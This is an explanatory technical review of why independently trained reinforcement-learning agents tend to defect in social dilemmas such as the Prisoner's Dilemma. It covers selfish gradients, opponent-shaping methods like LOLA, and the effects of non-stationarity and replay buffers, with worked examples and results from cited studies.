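# Why independently trained reinforcement learners defect in social dilemmas

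## Social dilemmas and independent learning: the background

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts its behaviour towards the actions that have earned it more. A single agent in a fixed environment normally earns more reward as it learns, but this may not hold when several agents share an environment. Each agent can get better at earning reward for itself while the group earns much less than it could, because the agents deplete a resource they all need or leave each other to do the work that all their rewards depend on.

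The loss can be large. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, trained agents with the same algorithm under two schemes, giving each agent either only its own reward or the group's total. In Clean Up, where apples grow only while somebody keeps a river free of pollution, the average return was 0 with individual rewards and 970 with the common reward. The figures were 67 and 420 in Harvest Open, a shared orchard, and 39 and 164 in Coins, a game for two. The gap was proportionally smaller in a mining game, at 446 and 726. Since the algorithm and the environment were the same in each comparison, the agents were clearly able to learn the better behaviour, but individual rewards led them to learn a worse one.

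### The payoffs of a social dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each individual gains by defecting, although all do better if all cooperate. Social dilemmas are a type of mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) describes it using two suspects whom the police hold apart and offer the same deal. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two years. Testifying therefore saves a suspect one year, whatever the other does. If both reason this way, each serves two years instead of the one they would have served had both stayed silent.

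Game theorists use four letters for the payoffs in such a game. R is the reward each player gets for mutual cooperation and P the punishment each gets for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a two-player game as a social dilemma when its payoffs meet four conditions:

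- R > P: mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation pays more than cooperating with a defector.
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation pays more than taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

A player may defect out of greed, to exploit a partner who cooperates, or out of fear, to avoid being exploited by a partner who defects. The Prisoner's Dilemma gives players both reasons. The running example is the version from Leibo and colleagues, with payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. In each cell of the payoff table, the first number is the row player's payoff.

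| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 4 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, a gain of one point either way. If the players meet only once, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Each defection also takes three points from the other player, so the pair's total falls from 6 to 4 with the first defection and to 2 with the second.

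Chicken (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 0) has greed but no fear, so a player does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. Stag Hunt (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1) has fear but no greed, so a player who expects the partner to cooperate does best by cooperating too.

With more than two players, payoffs depend on how many of the others cooperate. Guo and colleagues extend the same conditions to this case. Greed means that defecting yields a higher payoff than cooperating when many others cooperate, and fear means that it does so when few others cooperate. Free-riding, which is enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it, is the many-player form of greed.

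### Dilemmas that unfold over time

In a payoff table, cooperation is a single choice, but keeping a river clean takes a long series of actions, and an agent has to learn how to do it as well as whether to. Researchers model such settings as Markov games. At each step, each agent receives an observation that may show only part of the environment's state, and all agents act at once. Their joint action determines each agent's reward and the next state, possibly with some randomness. An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation.

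The Prisoner's Dilemma is a Markov game with a single state when the players have no memory. Barfuss and Meylahn (2022), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, let both players see the last round, which creates four states, one for each combination of moves. A policy can then respond to defection with defection, and lasting cooperation can also become an equilibrium.

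In larger Markov games no single action counts as "cooperate", so Leibo and colleagues apply the term to whole policies. They sort policies into cooperative and defecting sets by some measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks the other. They play policies from these sets against each other and take the long-run payoffs as R, P, S and T. If these payoffs meet the dilemma conditions from some starting state, the game is a sequential social dilemma. The cut-off between the sets is a matter of judgement, and policies in the middle may belong to neither. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) instead uses the price of anarchy, the ratio of the best total payoff the agents could reach to the total they get at equilibrium. It counts any game with a ratio above 1 as a social dilemma, whether the shortfall comes from greed, fear or something else.

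An agent's individual return is the sum of its own rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one step later counts relative to the same reward now. In the running example, permanent mutual cooperation gives each player a discounted return of 3/(1 − γ), and permanent mutual defection gives 1/(1 − γ). These returns are 300 and 100 at γ = 0.99, and 6 and 2 at γ = 0.5.

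The collective return is the sum of rewards over all agents. Researchers often leave it undiscounted, as *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) does, because they use it to judge the outcome. The learning rule of an agent that maximises its individual return contains no term for the collective return.

### How a single agent learns

Many of the experiments on this subject use Q-learning. The agent keeps a Q-value for every action in every state, an estimate of the long-run reward from taking that action there. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then revises one estimate:

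Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the agent's previous estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of this error is added to the estimate.

Suppose that α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that the agent's estimate for cooperating is 20, and that the best action in the next state is also worth 20. If the partner cooperates, the agent receives 3, the bracketed term is 3 + 18 − 20 = 1, and the estimate rises to 20.1. If the partner defects and the next state is worth the same, the agent receives 0, the bracketed term is −2, and the estimate falls to 19.8. The formula has no term for the partner, whose behaviour affects the update only through r and s′, like any other part of the environment.

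A table of Q-values works when there are few states. For images and other rich observations, researchers train a neural network, called a deep Q-network (DQN), to output the Q-values.

An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value might never find out that another was better. The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration. The agent takes the highest-valued action with probability 1 − ε and picks an action at random with probability ε, the exploration rate. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the lower-valued action 5% of the time, because half of its random picks are the higher-valued one. Many experiments start with a high exploration rate and lower it during training; Leibo and colleagues lowered it from 1.0 to 0.1.

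Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of choosing actions by Q-value. The agent estimates how its expected return would change if it made each action slightly more or less likely, then moves the probabilities a small step in the direction that raises the return fastest. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method of this kind, also limits how much one update can change the policy. In independent PPO, as *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) describes it, each agent computes its update from its own observations and reward.

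### What makes a learner independent

An independent learner learns from its own observations and rewards and treats other agents as part of the environment. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) presents this as a reduction to single-agent learning, in which each agent runs an algorithm such as the Q-learning rule above as though no other agent were learning. Leibo and colleagues call it a kind of bounded rationality because the agents do not reason about one another's learning.

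Independence in this sense concerns how an agent learns, so an independent learner can still see what others do. Albrecht and colleagues define it more strictly, requiring that agents neither observe nor use information about one another, but studies of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma are usually looser. Barfuss and Meylahn's agents, for example, see their partner's last move and can learn to retaliate. They are still independent learners because they treat that move as part of the state and have no model of a partner who adapts in turn.

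The obvious alternative is to train one central policy that chooses for every agent, but the number of joint actions grows quickly. As Albrecht and colleagues point out in their textbook, three agents with six actions each have 216 joint actions, and each additional agent multiplies that number by six. An independent learner chooses among only six actions, however many agents there are. In the textbook's example of a small foraging task with two agents, independent Q-learners mastered the task sooner than a central Q-learner, which had 36 joint actions to explore in each state, though both eventually reached the best joint behaviour.

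A central policy also needs a single reward to maximise. The natural choice is the sum of the agents' rewards, but that sum is the collective return, so maximising it removes the dilemma by assumption. A central policy is not always available either, because agents in separate places may have no way to communicate with one.

Independent learning is the standard baseline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as simple, scalable and easy to implement, but notes that it ignores the changes other learners cause in the environment. It often does well despite this. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that independent PPO, with modest tuning, is competitive with more elaborate methods in some cooperative tasks. However, agents in those tasks share a goal, so this success is little evidence of how independent learners fare when their rewards conflict.

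### Two readings of the evidence

The literature is split on whether independent learners can cooperate without being designed to. Barfuss and Meylahn call the conditions for learned cooperation "contested". They list ten works that suggest independent learners can cooperate spontaneously and five that argue this is unlikely. Several works on both sides concern pricing algorithms, where cooperation between sellers means collusion against buyers.

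The sceptical view is common in papers that propose remedies. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* argues that independent learning often leads agents to mutual defection unless somebody modifies their rewards or incentives. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) accepts that the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has cooperative equilibria, but calls them "notoriously hard to converge to" for agents that maximise their own reward.

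However, independent learners have clearly cooperated in several studies. Barfuss and Meylahn's own learners, with one round of memory, a high discount factor and little exploration, learned to cooperate in up to 80% of runs. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learners can learn to cooperate in self-play, where a learner trains against itself, and finds similar behaviour in deep Q-learning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), even Q-learners with no record of past play moved in and out of cooperation in irregular cycles when the gain from cooperating was high. They settled on defection only when that gain was low. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes learners that sustain cooperation but fall back into defection when they ignore experience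 or become short-sighted.

Both camps cite the 2017 experiments of Leibo and colleagues. Barfuss and Meylahn list them among the works that point to spontaneous cooperation, while *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) cites them as showing that independent agents "converge to defection". Each citation reflects only half of the result, since the agents became aggressive when apples were scarce and left each other largely alone when apples were plentiful.

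Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, recall the Folk Theorem, which states that a long enough repeated game has equilibria for nearly every payoff that a rational player could accept. These equilibria include permanent defection and near-complete cooperation, and the theorem does not predict which one a group of learners will reach. Their simulations show that a small difference among the learners can change the outcome. They had 2,500 agents play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each adjusting its strategy by gradient ascent on its own payoff. The whole population ended in unconditional defection when all agents had the same learning rate, but when the rates varied around the same average, it ended in generous tit-for-tat, a rule that returns cooperation and forgives some defections.

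The learners in that second population were no less selfish than those in the first, so selfish rewards and independent learning cannot by themselves explain why so many groups of learners defect. The question is then which features of the learner and the environment decide the outcome.

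## The selfish gradient: why each learning step favours defection

The simplest case to analyse is two agents without memory playing the running Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1. Each agent's policy is then just its probability of cooperating, p for agent 1 and q for agent 2, and learning can only change p and q.

### One step without memory

Agent 1's expected reward is the average of the four payoffs, each weighted by the probability of its outcome:

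V₁ = 3pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 4(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 3q

The game is symmetric, so agent 2's expected reward is V₂ = 1 − q + 3p. The derivative of V₁ with respect to p is −1 for any q, and that of V₂ is +3, so the derivative of V₁ + V₂ is +2. If agent 1 raises its probability of cooperating by 0.1, it loses 0.1 points a round, its partner gains 0.3 and the pair gains 0.2.

An agent that climbs the gradient of its own reward uses only the −1. Agent 2 does the same with q, and both probabilities fall to zero. Suppose both start at 0.5, where each agent earns 2 points a round. Each gains 0.5 from its own move towards defection but loses 1.5 from its partner's, so it ends with 1. This happens even though every step raised the reward of the agent that took it, given what the other was doing at the time.

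Real learners have to estimate the gradient from play. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* gives the basic policy-gradient rule, which multiplies the agent's own return, minus a baseline, by the gradient of the log-probability of the action it took. Suppose p and q are both 0.5, the baseline is the average reward of 2, and agent 1 adjusts its log-odds of cooperating, log(p/(1 − p)). The four equally likely outcomes change its policy as follows.

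| Agent 1, agent 2 | Agent 1's reward | Reward minus baseline | Change in log-odds of cooperating (× step size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | +2 | −1 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | −1 | +0.5 |

Two of these four experiences favour cooperation. One of them is mutual defection, which pays less than average and so makes defection less likely. The other two experiences have twice the effect, so the average change is −0.25. A noisy learner can therefore drift towards cooperation for a while, but the expected step is always towards defection.

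The replicator equation, a standard biological model of how natural selection changes the mix of strategies in a population, also leads to defection. A strategy's share grows in proportion to the difference between its payoff and the population's average payoff. Cooperators here always earn one point less than defectors, so their share p changes at the rate −p(1 − p), and their log-odds fall by one per unit of time. A population that is 99% cooperators reaches 50% after 4.6 units and 1% after another 4.6. The policy-gradient learner in the table moves in the same direction and ends at the same point, but it moves more slowly when p is near 0 or 1.

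This result depends on the payoffs. For any two-player game of this form, the derivative of agent 1's reward with respect to p is q(R − T) + (1 − q)(S − P). When the game has both greed and fear, as the Prisoner's Dilemma does, the derivative is negative for every q, so the selfish gradient favours defection from every starting point. In the versions of Chicken and Stag Hunt given earlier, the derivative is 1 − 2q for Chicken and 2q − 1 for Stag Hunt, so its sign depends on how often the partner cooperates.

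Games with longer action sequences can have the same structure. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) uses a version of Coins in which a player scores one point for taking any coin, but the other player loses two if the coin was theirs. Taking the partner's coin therefore gains the taker one point and loses the pair one point overall. Agents trained on their own rewards took coins of every colour and averaged 2 points a game when they played each other. Agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards left each other's coins alone and averaged 68.

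### Why memory does not help at the start

Lasting cooperation can be an equilibrium when agents have memory. But an agent gains from cooperating only if its partner already reciprocates, and an untrained partner usually does not.

Suppose that agent 2 cooperates half the time, whatever happened before. A Q-learner that starts with an exploration rate of 1 does exactly this, and an untrained network does roughly this because its random initial weights tend to give both actions similar probabilities for every input. Against such a partner, agent 1 earns an average of 1.5 points in the current round by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting. Its choice does not affect what agent 2 does next, so no later reward makes up for the point lost by cooperating. Defecting after every history is therefore the best response, whatever agent 1's discount factor and however long its memory. At γ = 0.96, the expected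 discounted return is 62.5 points for always defecting and 37.5 for always cooperating.

Agent 1's best response depends on how strongly its partner reacts to its actions, not on how often the partner cooperates. Defection would be the best response even to a partner who cooperated 90% of the time regardless of history. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability a after agent 1 has cooperated and b after agent 1 has defected. By cooperating, agent 1 loses one point now and gains an average of 3(a − b) points in the next round, so cooperation is better only if 3γ(a − b) > 1. At γ = 0.96, the partner must be at least 35 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, whereas for a random partner the difference is zero.

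Since both agents start out this way, each learns to cooperate less after every history, and neither gives the other a reason to stop. Mutual cooperation, which could teach them otherwise, also becomes rare. Once each agent cooperates in only 10% of rounds, both cooperate in about 1%. Early training therefore usually leads towards defection, though a pair may escape if its initial policies happen to be responsive enough.

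Lerer and Peysakhovich tested learners with one round of memory in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents could have learned tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, and each game began as though both had just cooperated. Even so, the agents learned to cooperate reliably only when the temptation payoff was so low that the game was no longer a dilemma. Lerer and Peysakhovich call these conditions extremely favourable, which is only partly true. They set mutual cooperation at 1, mutual defection at 0 and the sucker's loss at 1.5 times the temptation payoff. At a temptation payoff of 1.5, an agent would gain 0.5 by defecting against a cooperator but lose 2.25 by cooperating with a defector. These two amounts are equal in the running example, so cooperation was much riskier for their agents.

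A partner that responds to defection can lead a selfish learner to cooperate without any change to the learner. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, trained independent PPO agents to maximise their own rewards in a game with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1. Two such agents ended in full mutual defection, with a joint reward of 2 out of a possible 6. A PPO agent exploited a partner that always tried to cooperate, earning 3.7 a round to the partner's 0.7. But when it faced a pre-trained partner that cooperated by default and punished defection for a while, the joint reward rose to 5.99.

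### The term that naive learners leave out

The calculations so far hold the partner's policy fixed during each step. In fact the partner is also learning, and what it learns depends on how agent 1 behaves. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call an agent that ignores this a naive learner. Its update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁

where θ₁ stands for the parameters of agent 1's policy, δ is its learning rate, and ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁.

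Their alternative, known as LOLA, looks one step ahead. It assumes that agent 2 is about to take a naive step of its own, η∇₂V₂, where η is agent 2's learning rate. Agent 1 then maximises the return it expects after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂). For small steps this is approximately V₁ plus the effect of agent 2's step on V₁. Differentiating with respect to θ₁, while treating ∇₂V₁ as fixed, gives

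θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The naive learner omits the last term, whose first factor, ∇₂V₁, measures how much agent 1's return depends on agent 2's policy. The second factor, ∇₁∇₂V₂, measures how a change in agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns. If agent 2 does not learn, η is zero and the naive update is correct.

An agent that maximises its own return has no reason to count the +3 omitted from the first calculation, which benefits somebody else, but it would want to include the omitted LOLA term, which concerns its own future return.

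Without memory, however, the extra term would not help. In the running example, V₂ = 1 − q + 3p has no product of p and q, so agent 2's gradient is −1 whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 therefore cannot influence what agent 2 learns, and the extra term is zero. With the equally common payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, the extra term is negative, and a memoryless LOLA agent would move towards defection faster than a naive one.

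Memory changes this because it lets agent 1 make its behaviour conditional. Suppose agent 1 now cooperates with probability a after agent 2 cooperates and b after agent 2 defects, while agent 2 still ignores history. Agent 2's gain from one more act of cooperation is −1 + 3γ(a − b). Agent 1 can raise this gain by increasing a or reducing b, and it benefits when agent 2 cooperates more. The omitted term therefore favours raising a and lowering b, towards tit-for-tat, whereas the naive gradient lowers both. If agent 1 reached full tit-for-tat, with a = 1 and b = 0, agent 2's gain from cooperating would be +1.88 at γ = 0.96, and even a naive agent 2 would learn to cooperate.

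Reciprocity therefore benefits an agent mainly by changing what its partner learns, which a naive learner does not take into account. This also makes reciprocity hard to keep, because an agent whose partner always cooperates loses nothing in the short run if it stops responding to defection. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents (2020)* examined a Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent can check its partner's move before choosing its own. Naive learners usually ended in mutual defection. The experiment then started pairs close to a strategy that checks about 95% of the time and usually copies the partner's move. Naive and LOLA pairs both cooperated at first, and both became more forgiving than that strategy. LOLA's extra term kept its learners checking almost every time.

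A more recent version of the term avoids second derivatives and works with PPO. It uses advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out for an agent than that agent's average. As *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* presents it, the method, called Advantage Alignment, replaces agent 1's advantage A₁ with

A₁ + βγ × (discounted sum of agent 1's past advantages) × A₂

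where β sets the weight of the extra term and A₂ is agent 2's advantage from the current actions. If the game has gone well for agent 1 so far, the term favours actions that also benefit agent 2. If it has gone badly, the term favours actions that hurt agent 2. Setting β to zero gives back the naive learner.

### Naive and opponent-aware learners compared

Foerster and colleagues compared the two update rules in an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0.96. Each agent received −1 a round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. An agent's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In one version the agents calculated their gradients exactly, and in the other they estimated them from batches of 4,000 games. The table gives the average reward per round at the end of 50 training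 runs.

| | Exact gradients | Estimated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| Two LOLA learners | −1.06 | −1.17 |

The naive learners did no better with exact gradients, so sampling noise cannot explain why they defected. The LOLA learners mostly settled on tit-for-tat (81% with exact gradients and 66% with estimated ones). Foerster and colleagues also report about 20% tit-for-tat for the naive learners, but a fifth of those pairs cannot have cooperated, since their average reward would then have been about −1.8.

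In a separate experiment with exact gradients, a LOLA learner played a naive learner and earned −1.28, while the naive learner earned −1.54. Two naive learners earned −1.99 each, so both agents did better when one of them took the other's learning into account than when neither did.

LOLA assumes that its partner is naive, which is false when two LOLA learners meet. *COLA (2022)* calls such agents "arrogant" because each assumes it can shape the other's learning without adapting to being shaped itself. The exact version of LOLA also needs access to the partner's policy parameters. When the agents in Coins had to infer these from behaviour, the share of their collected coins that matched their own colour fell from about 80% to about 60%.

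Naive learners have done no better in later experiments. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exact-gradient comparison and obtained −1.98 for naive learners and −1.04 for LOLA. (Lee, Wang and colleagues also had to rebuild Advantage Alignment's Prisoner's Dilemma experiment without the original code, and none of their six runs reproduced the published result.) In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used PPO to train pairs of small language models on the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, showing each model the previous round. Both models ended at exactly 1.00 a round, the payoff for mutual defection, in all five runs. Giving one of them a running count of all earlier outcomes in the game made no difference.

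Experiments by Lee and colleagues also show directly that a partner's learning can be steered. They used automated search to find an update rule, DUOS, that maximises an agent's reward over a whole course of learning, and paired it with a naive learner. By the end, the naive learner was cooperating in 93% of rounds and DUOS in only 16%. Over the whole run, DUOS averaged 3.96 points a round and the naive learner 0.90, compared with 1 point each for mutual defection. The naive learner had exact access to DUOS's current policy, whereas DUOS observed only the moves and its own payoffs. When the researchers replayed the runs with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds. Its earlier cooperation had therefore depended on how DUOS changed its policy as the naive learner adapted.

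An agent that anticipates its partner's learning is still selfish, and it may use this ability to exploit the partner instead of cooperating. In the language-model experiments of Garcia Segura and colleagues, an agent trained to shape its partner earned 3.96 a round, while its naive partner earned 0.10. Two such agents do not always cooperate with each other either. Model-Free Opponent Shaping, one of the methods that Lee and colleagues tested, learns by trial and error how to influence a partner over many updates. After training only against naive learners, it scored slightly worse against a copy of itself than naive learners did against each other. A version that was increasingly paired with another learner of its own kind during training reached almost full cooperation.

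## Learning against a moving target: non-stationarity and lost convergence guarantees

A naive learner treats its partner as part of a fixed environment. When the environment is fixed, a Q-learning agent's estimates are proven to reach the correct values from any starting point. The proof does not cover two agents that learn at the same time, because each keeps changing the rewards the other is trying to estimate. This drift is called non-stationarity, and some researchers blame it for defection.

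### What the convergence proof requires

*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proved that Q-values converge with probability 1 to those of the best possible policy. The theorem covers finitely many states and actions with bounded rewards, and it requires the conditions below.

| Condition | One learner | Two learners |
|---|---|---|
| An action in a given state always has the same average reward and the same chances of leading to each next state | Holds in a fixed environment | Fails while the partner's policy is changing |
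| The agent tries every action in every state without end | Holds if exploration continues | Can hold, but a neglected action may wait a very long time |
| Learning rates shrink, but not too fast | The designer can arrange it | The designer can arrange it, but the agent then adapts slowly to its partner |
| The agent stores a separate value for each state and action | Holds for tables, not for neural networks | The same |

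*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) states the third condition precisely. For each state and action, the learning rates at successive updates must add up to infinity, while their squares must add up to a finite number. The first requirement lets an estimate move as far as necessary from a bad starting value, and an agent can meet it only by trying the action in that state infinitely often. The second makes random errors average out. A learning rate of 1/n at the nth update meets both, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit and the squares add up to about 1.64. A constant rate of 0.01 meets only the first, so the estimates never stop fluctuating.

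A learning partner breaks the first condition in the table. In the running example, cooperating earns an average of 3q points a round and defecting earns 1 + 3q, where q is the partner's probability of cooperating. If q falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the average reward for cooperating falls from 1.5 to 0.3 and the average reward for defecting falls from 2.5 to 1.3. An estimate that was correct early in training is then wrong, although the rules of the game have not changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's return can shift in this way even after it has stopped learning.

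Shrinking learning rates make the problem worse. With a rate of 1/n, an estimate is the plain average of everything the agent has experienced. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0 defects 1,000 times against a cooperator, who then switches to permanent defection. After another 1,000 defections, the agent still values defecting at 2.5 points, although defecting now earns only 1. An agent with a constant rate of 0.01 would value it at 1.02 just 500 rounds after the switch. The designer therefore has to choose between estimates that settle and estimates that keep up with the partner.

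Most designers let their learners keep adapting. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) argue that algorithms in real markets will probably have to keep exploring too, because conditions there keep changing. They studied pairs of Q-learners with one round of memory and constant learning and exploration rates. Such pairs keep moving between combinations of strategies, so Meylahn and Schäfer measure the share of time each pair spends cooperating rather than a final outcome.

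Learning can still converge without the guarantee. If the partner's policy stops changing, the environment is fixed again and the theorem applies from then on. Deep Q-networks lack the guarantee even when they learn alone, because Watkins and Dayan's proof requires Q-values to be stored in a table.

### Old experience with earlier partners

Deep Q-learning usually uses a replay buffer, a store of past experiences from which the agent draws random batches for training. Each experience consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Replay makes training more stable and lets the agent learn from each experience many times.

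Watkins and Dayan had already noted that reusing experience biases the agent towards the particular sample it has collected. An agent that reused its records endlessly would learn the best policy for that sample rather than for the environment. When the partner is also learning, the sample includes rounds against policies that the partner has since abandoned. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) argues that independent Q-learners can cope with a changing partner as long as they track it gradually, but that obsolete experience in a replay buffer continually disrupts their learning.

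How much harm this does depends on the game. Suppose a buffer filled up while the partner's cooperation rate fell steadily from 50% to 10%, so the partner cooperates in 30% of the records on average. In the running example without memory, the agent then overvalues both actions by 0.6 points, but it still correctly values defecting one point above cooperating. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, cooperating is better only if the partner cooperates more than half the time, so old records can keep an agent defecting after its partner has become cooperative, or cooperating after its partner has stopped.

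Memory creates a similar risk in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At γ = 0.96, cooperation gives the agent a higher return if the partner is at least 35 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Suppose the partner has just learned to reciprocate and the difference is now 60 points. If half of the records date from when the partner ignored the agent's moves, the difference in the buffer is only about 30 points, and defecting still looks better. Partners usually start out unresponsive, so old data will tend to delay cooperation here, although it would also delay the agent's reaction if the partner stopped reciprocating.

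The simplest remedies are to keep the buffer short, as Leibo and colleagues did, or to do without one, but both give up some of the benefits of replay. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues propose two others. The first stores the probability with which the other agents chose their actions, and weights each record by the current probability of those actions divided by the stored one. If a partner used to cooperate half the time and now does so 10% of the time, a record of its cooperation gets a weight of 0.2 and a record of its defection 1.8. This method requires access to the other agents' policies, and the weights can become very large. The second adds a "fingerprint" to each observation, a few numbers that indicate when in training the record was made. In a StarCraft combat task, both methods let independent learners use replay successfully, though the agents shared a single reward.

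Replay does not always distort learning. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in the Infinite Memory Limit* (Barfuss, 2020) showed that a learner with one form of replay keeps the core features of batch learning, in which agents play many rounds with fixed policies before each update.

### A model of two Q-learners

Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, examined the moving target in about the simplest setting possible. Two Q-learners without memory play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.01. Instead of epsilon-greedy exploration, they use a Boltzmann policy, which makes an action more likely the higher its value. An agent cooperates with probability

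1 / (1 + e^((Q(D) − Q(C))/T))

where Q(C) and Q(D) are its values for cooperating and defecting, and the temperature T sets how much it explores. At T = 1, the agent cooperates half the time if the two values are equal, 27% of the time if defection leads by one point and 0.7% of the time if it leads by five.

In each round, an agent updates only the value of the action it took. Goll and colleagues replace the random updates with their average, so that the value of action a changes in each round by

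α × π(a) × [expected reward from a + γ max Q − Q(a)]

where π(a) is the probability of taking that action. This factor creates a gap in update frequency. An agent that cooperates in 1% of rounds updates its value for defecting 99 times as often as its value for cooperating, so the second can remain wrong for a long time. Several earlier models left the factor out and in effect updated both values in every round.

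The model has a single fixed point, at which neither agent's values change on average. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), so defecting leads by 1 + p. Both agents are at rest when

p = 1 / (1 + e^(1 + p))

which gives p ≈ 0.227. The discount factor does not appear because the next round is worth the same after either action. The remaining 23% of cooperation comes from exploration, and it shrinks to zero as the temperature does.

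In the earlier models, the agents reach this point within a few hundred steps at any discount factor. Those models describe some real algorithms, such as batch learning with large batches and a version of Q-learning that raises the learning rate for rarely chosen actions. Ordinary Q-learners can behave very differently.

### Cooperation that lasts without being an equilibrium

In one run with γ = 0.8, the agents started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and with all their values close to zero. They soon cooperated almost fully and continued to do so for about two million steps before cooperation collapsed.

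The agents kept cooperating because they almost never tried defecting. Under steady mutual cooperation, the value of cooperating approaches 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. If the value of defecting is still 2, the agent defects about once in 440,000 rounds. When it does, it earns 5 points and raises its value for defecting by 0.01 × (5 + 0.8 × 15 − 2) = 0.15, which makes the next defection about 16% more likely. The correction is extremely slow at first and then speeds up. Goll and colleagues call such a phase metastable, meaning that it looks like an equilibrium while one of the values is still drifting.

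Starting values therefore matter. When Goll and colleagues started the values around 25, the most that any policy could earn, no such phases occurred, probably because every action then earns less than the agent expects, so its value falls and the agent tries the other one. A higher discount factor has the opposite effect, because it raises the value of steady cooperation while the temperature stays the same. At γ = 0.97, that value is 100. A pair that began at 90% cooperation in the model stayed near full cooperation for longer than anyone could feasibly simulate, although this was not an equilibrium.

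Some experiments may therefore seem to show stable cooperation only because they ended too early. In the simulations with γ = 0.8, some pairs still appeared settled on mutual cooperation after 100,000 steps. Goll and colleagues recommend tracking every Q-value, not just the agents' behaviour, because a slow drift in a neglected value may be the only sign that cooperation is temporary.

Under epsilon-greedy exploration, the same gap in update frequency can sustain cooperation indefinitely, at least in an idealised model. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a donation game, in which a cooperator gives up c points so that its partner gains b. Mutual defection is the only outcome in which each agent plays a best response. However, the learners can also settle where each one's estimated values for cooperating and defecting are equal, provided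 that the exploration rate is below 1 − √(c/b). The running example is a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus one point for each player in every round, so its threshold is 0.42. According to the paper's formula, cooperation is the higher-valued action 97% of the time at an exploration rate of 0.1.

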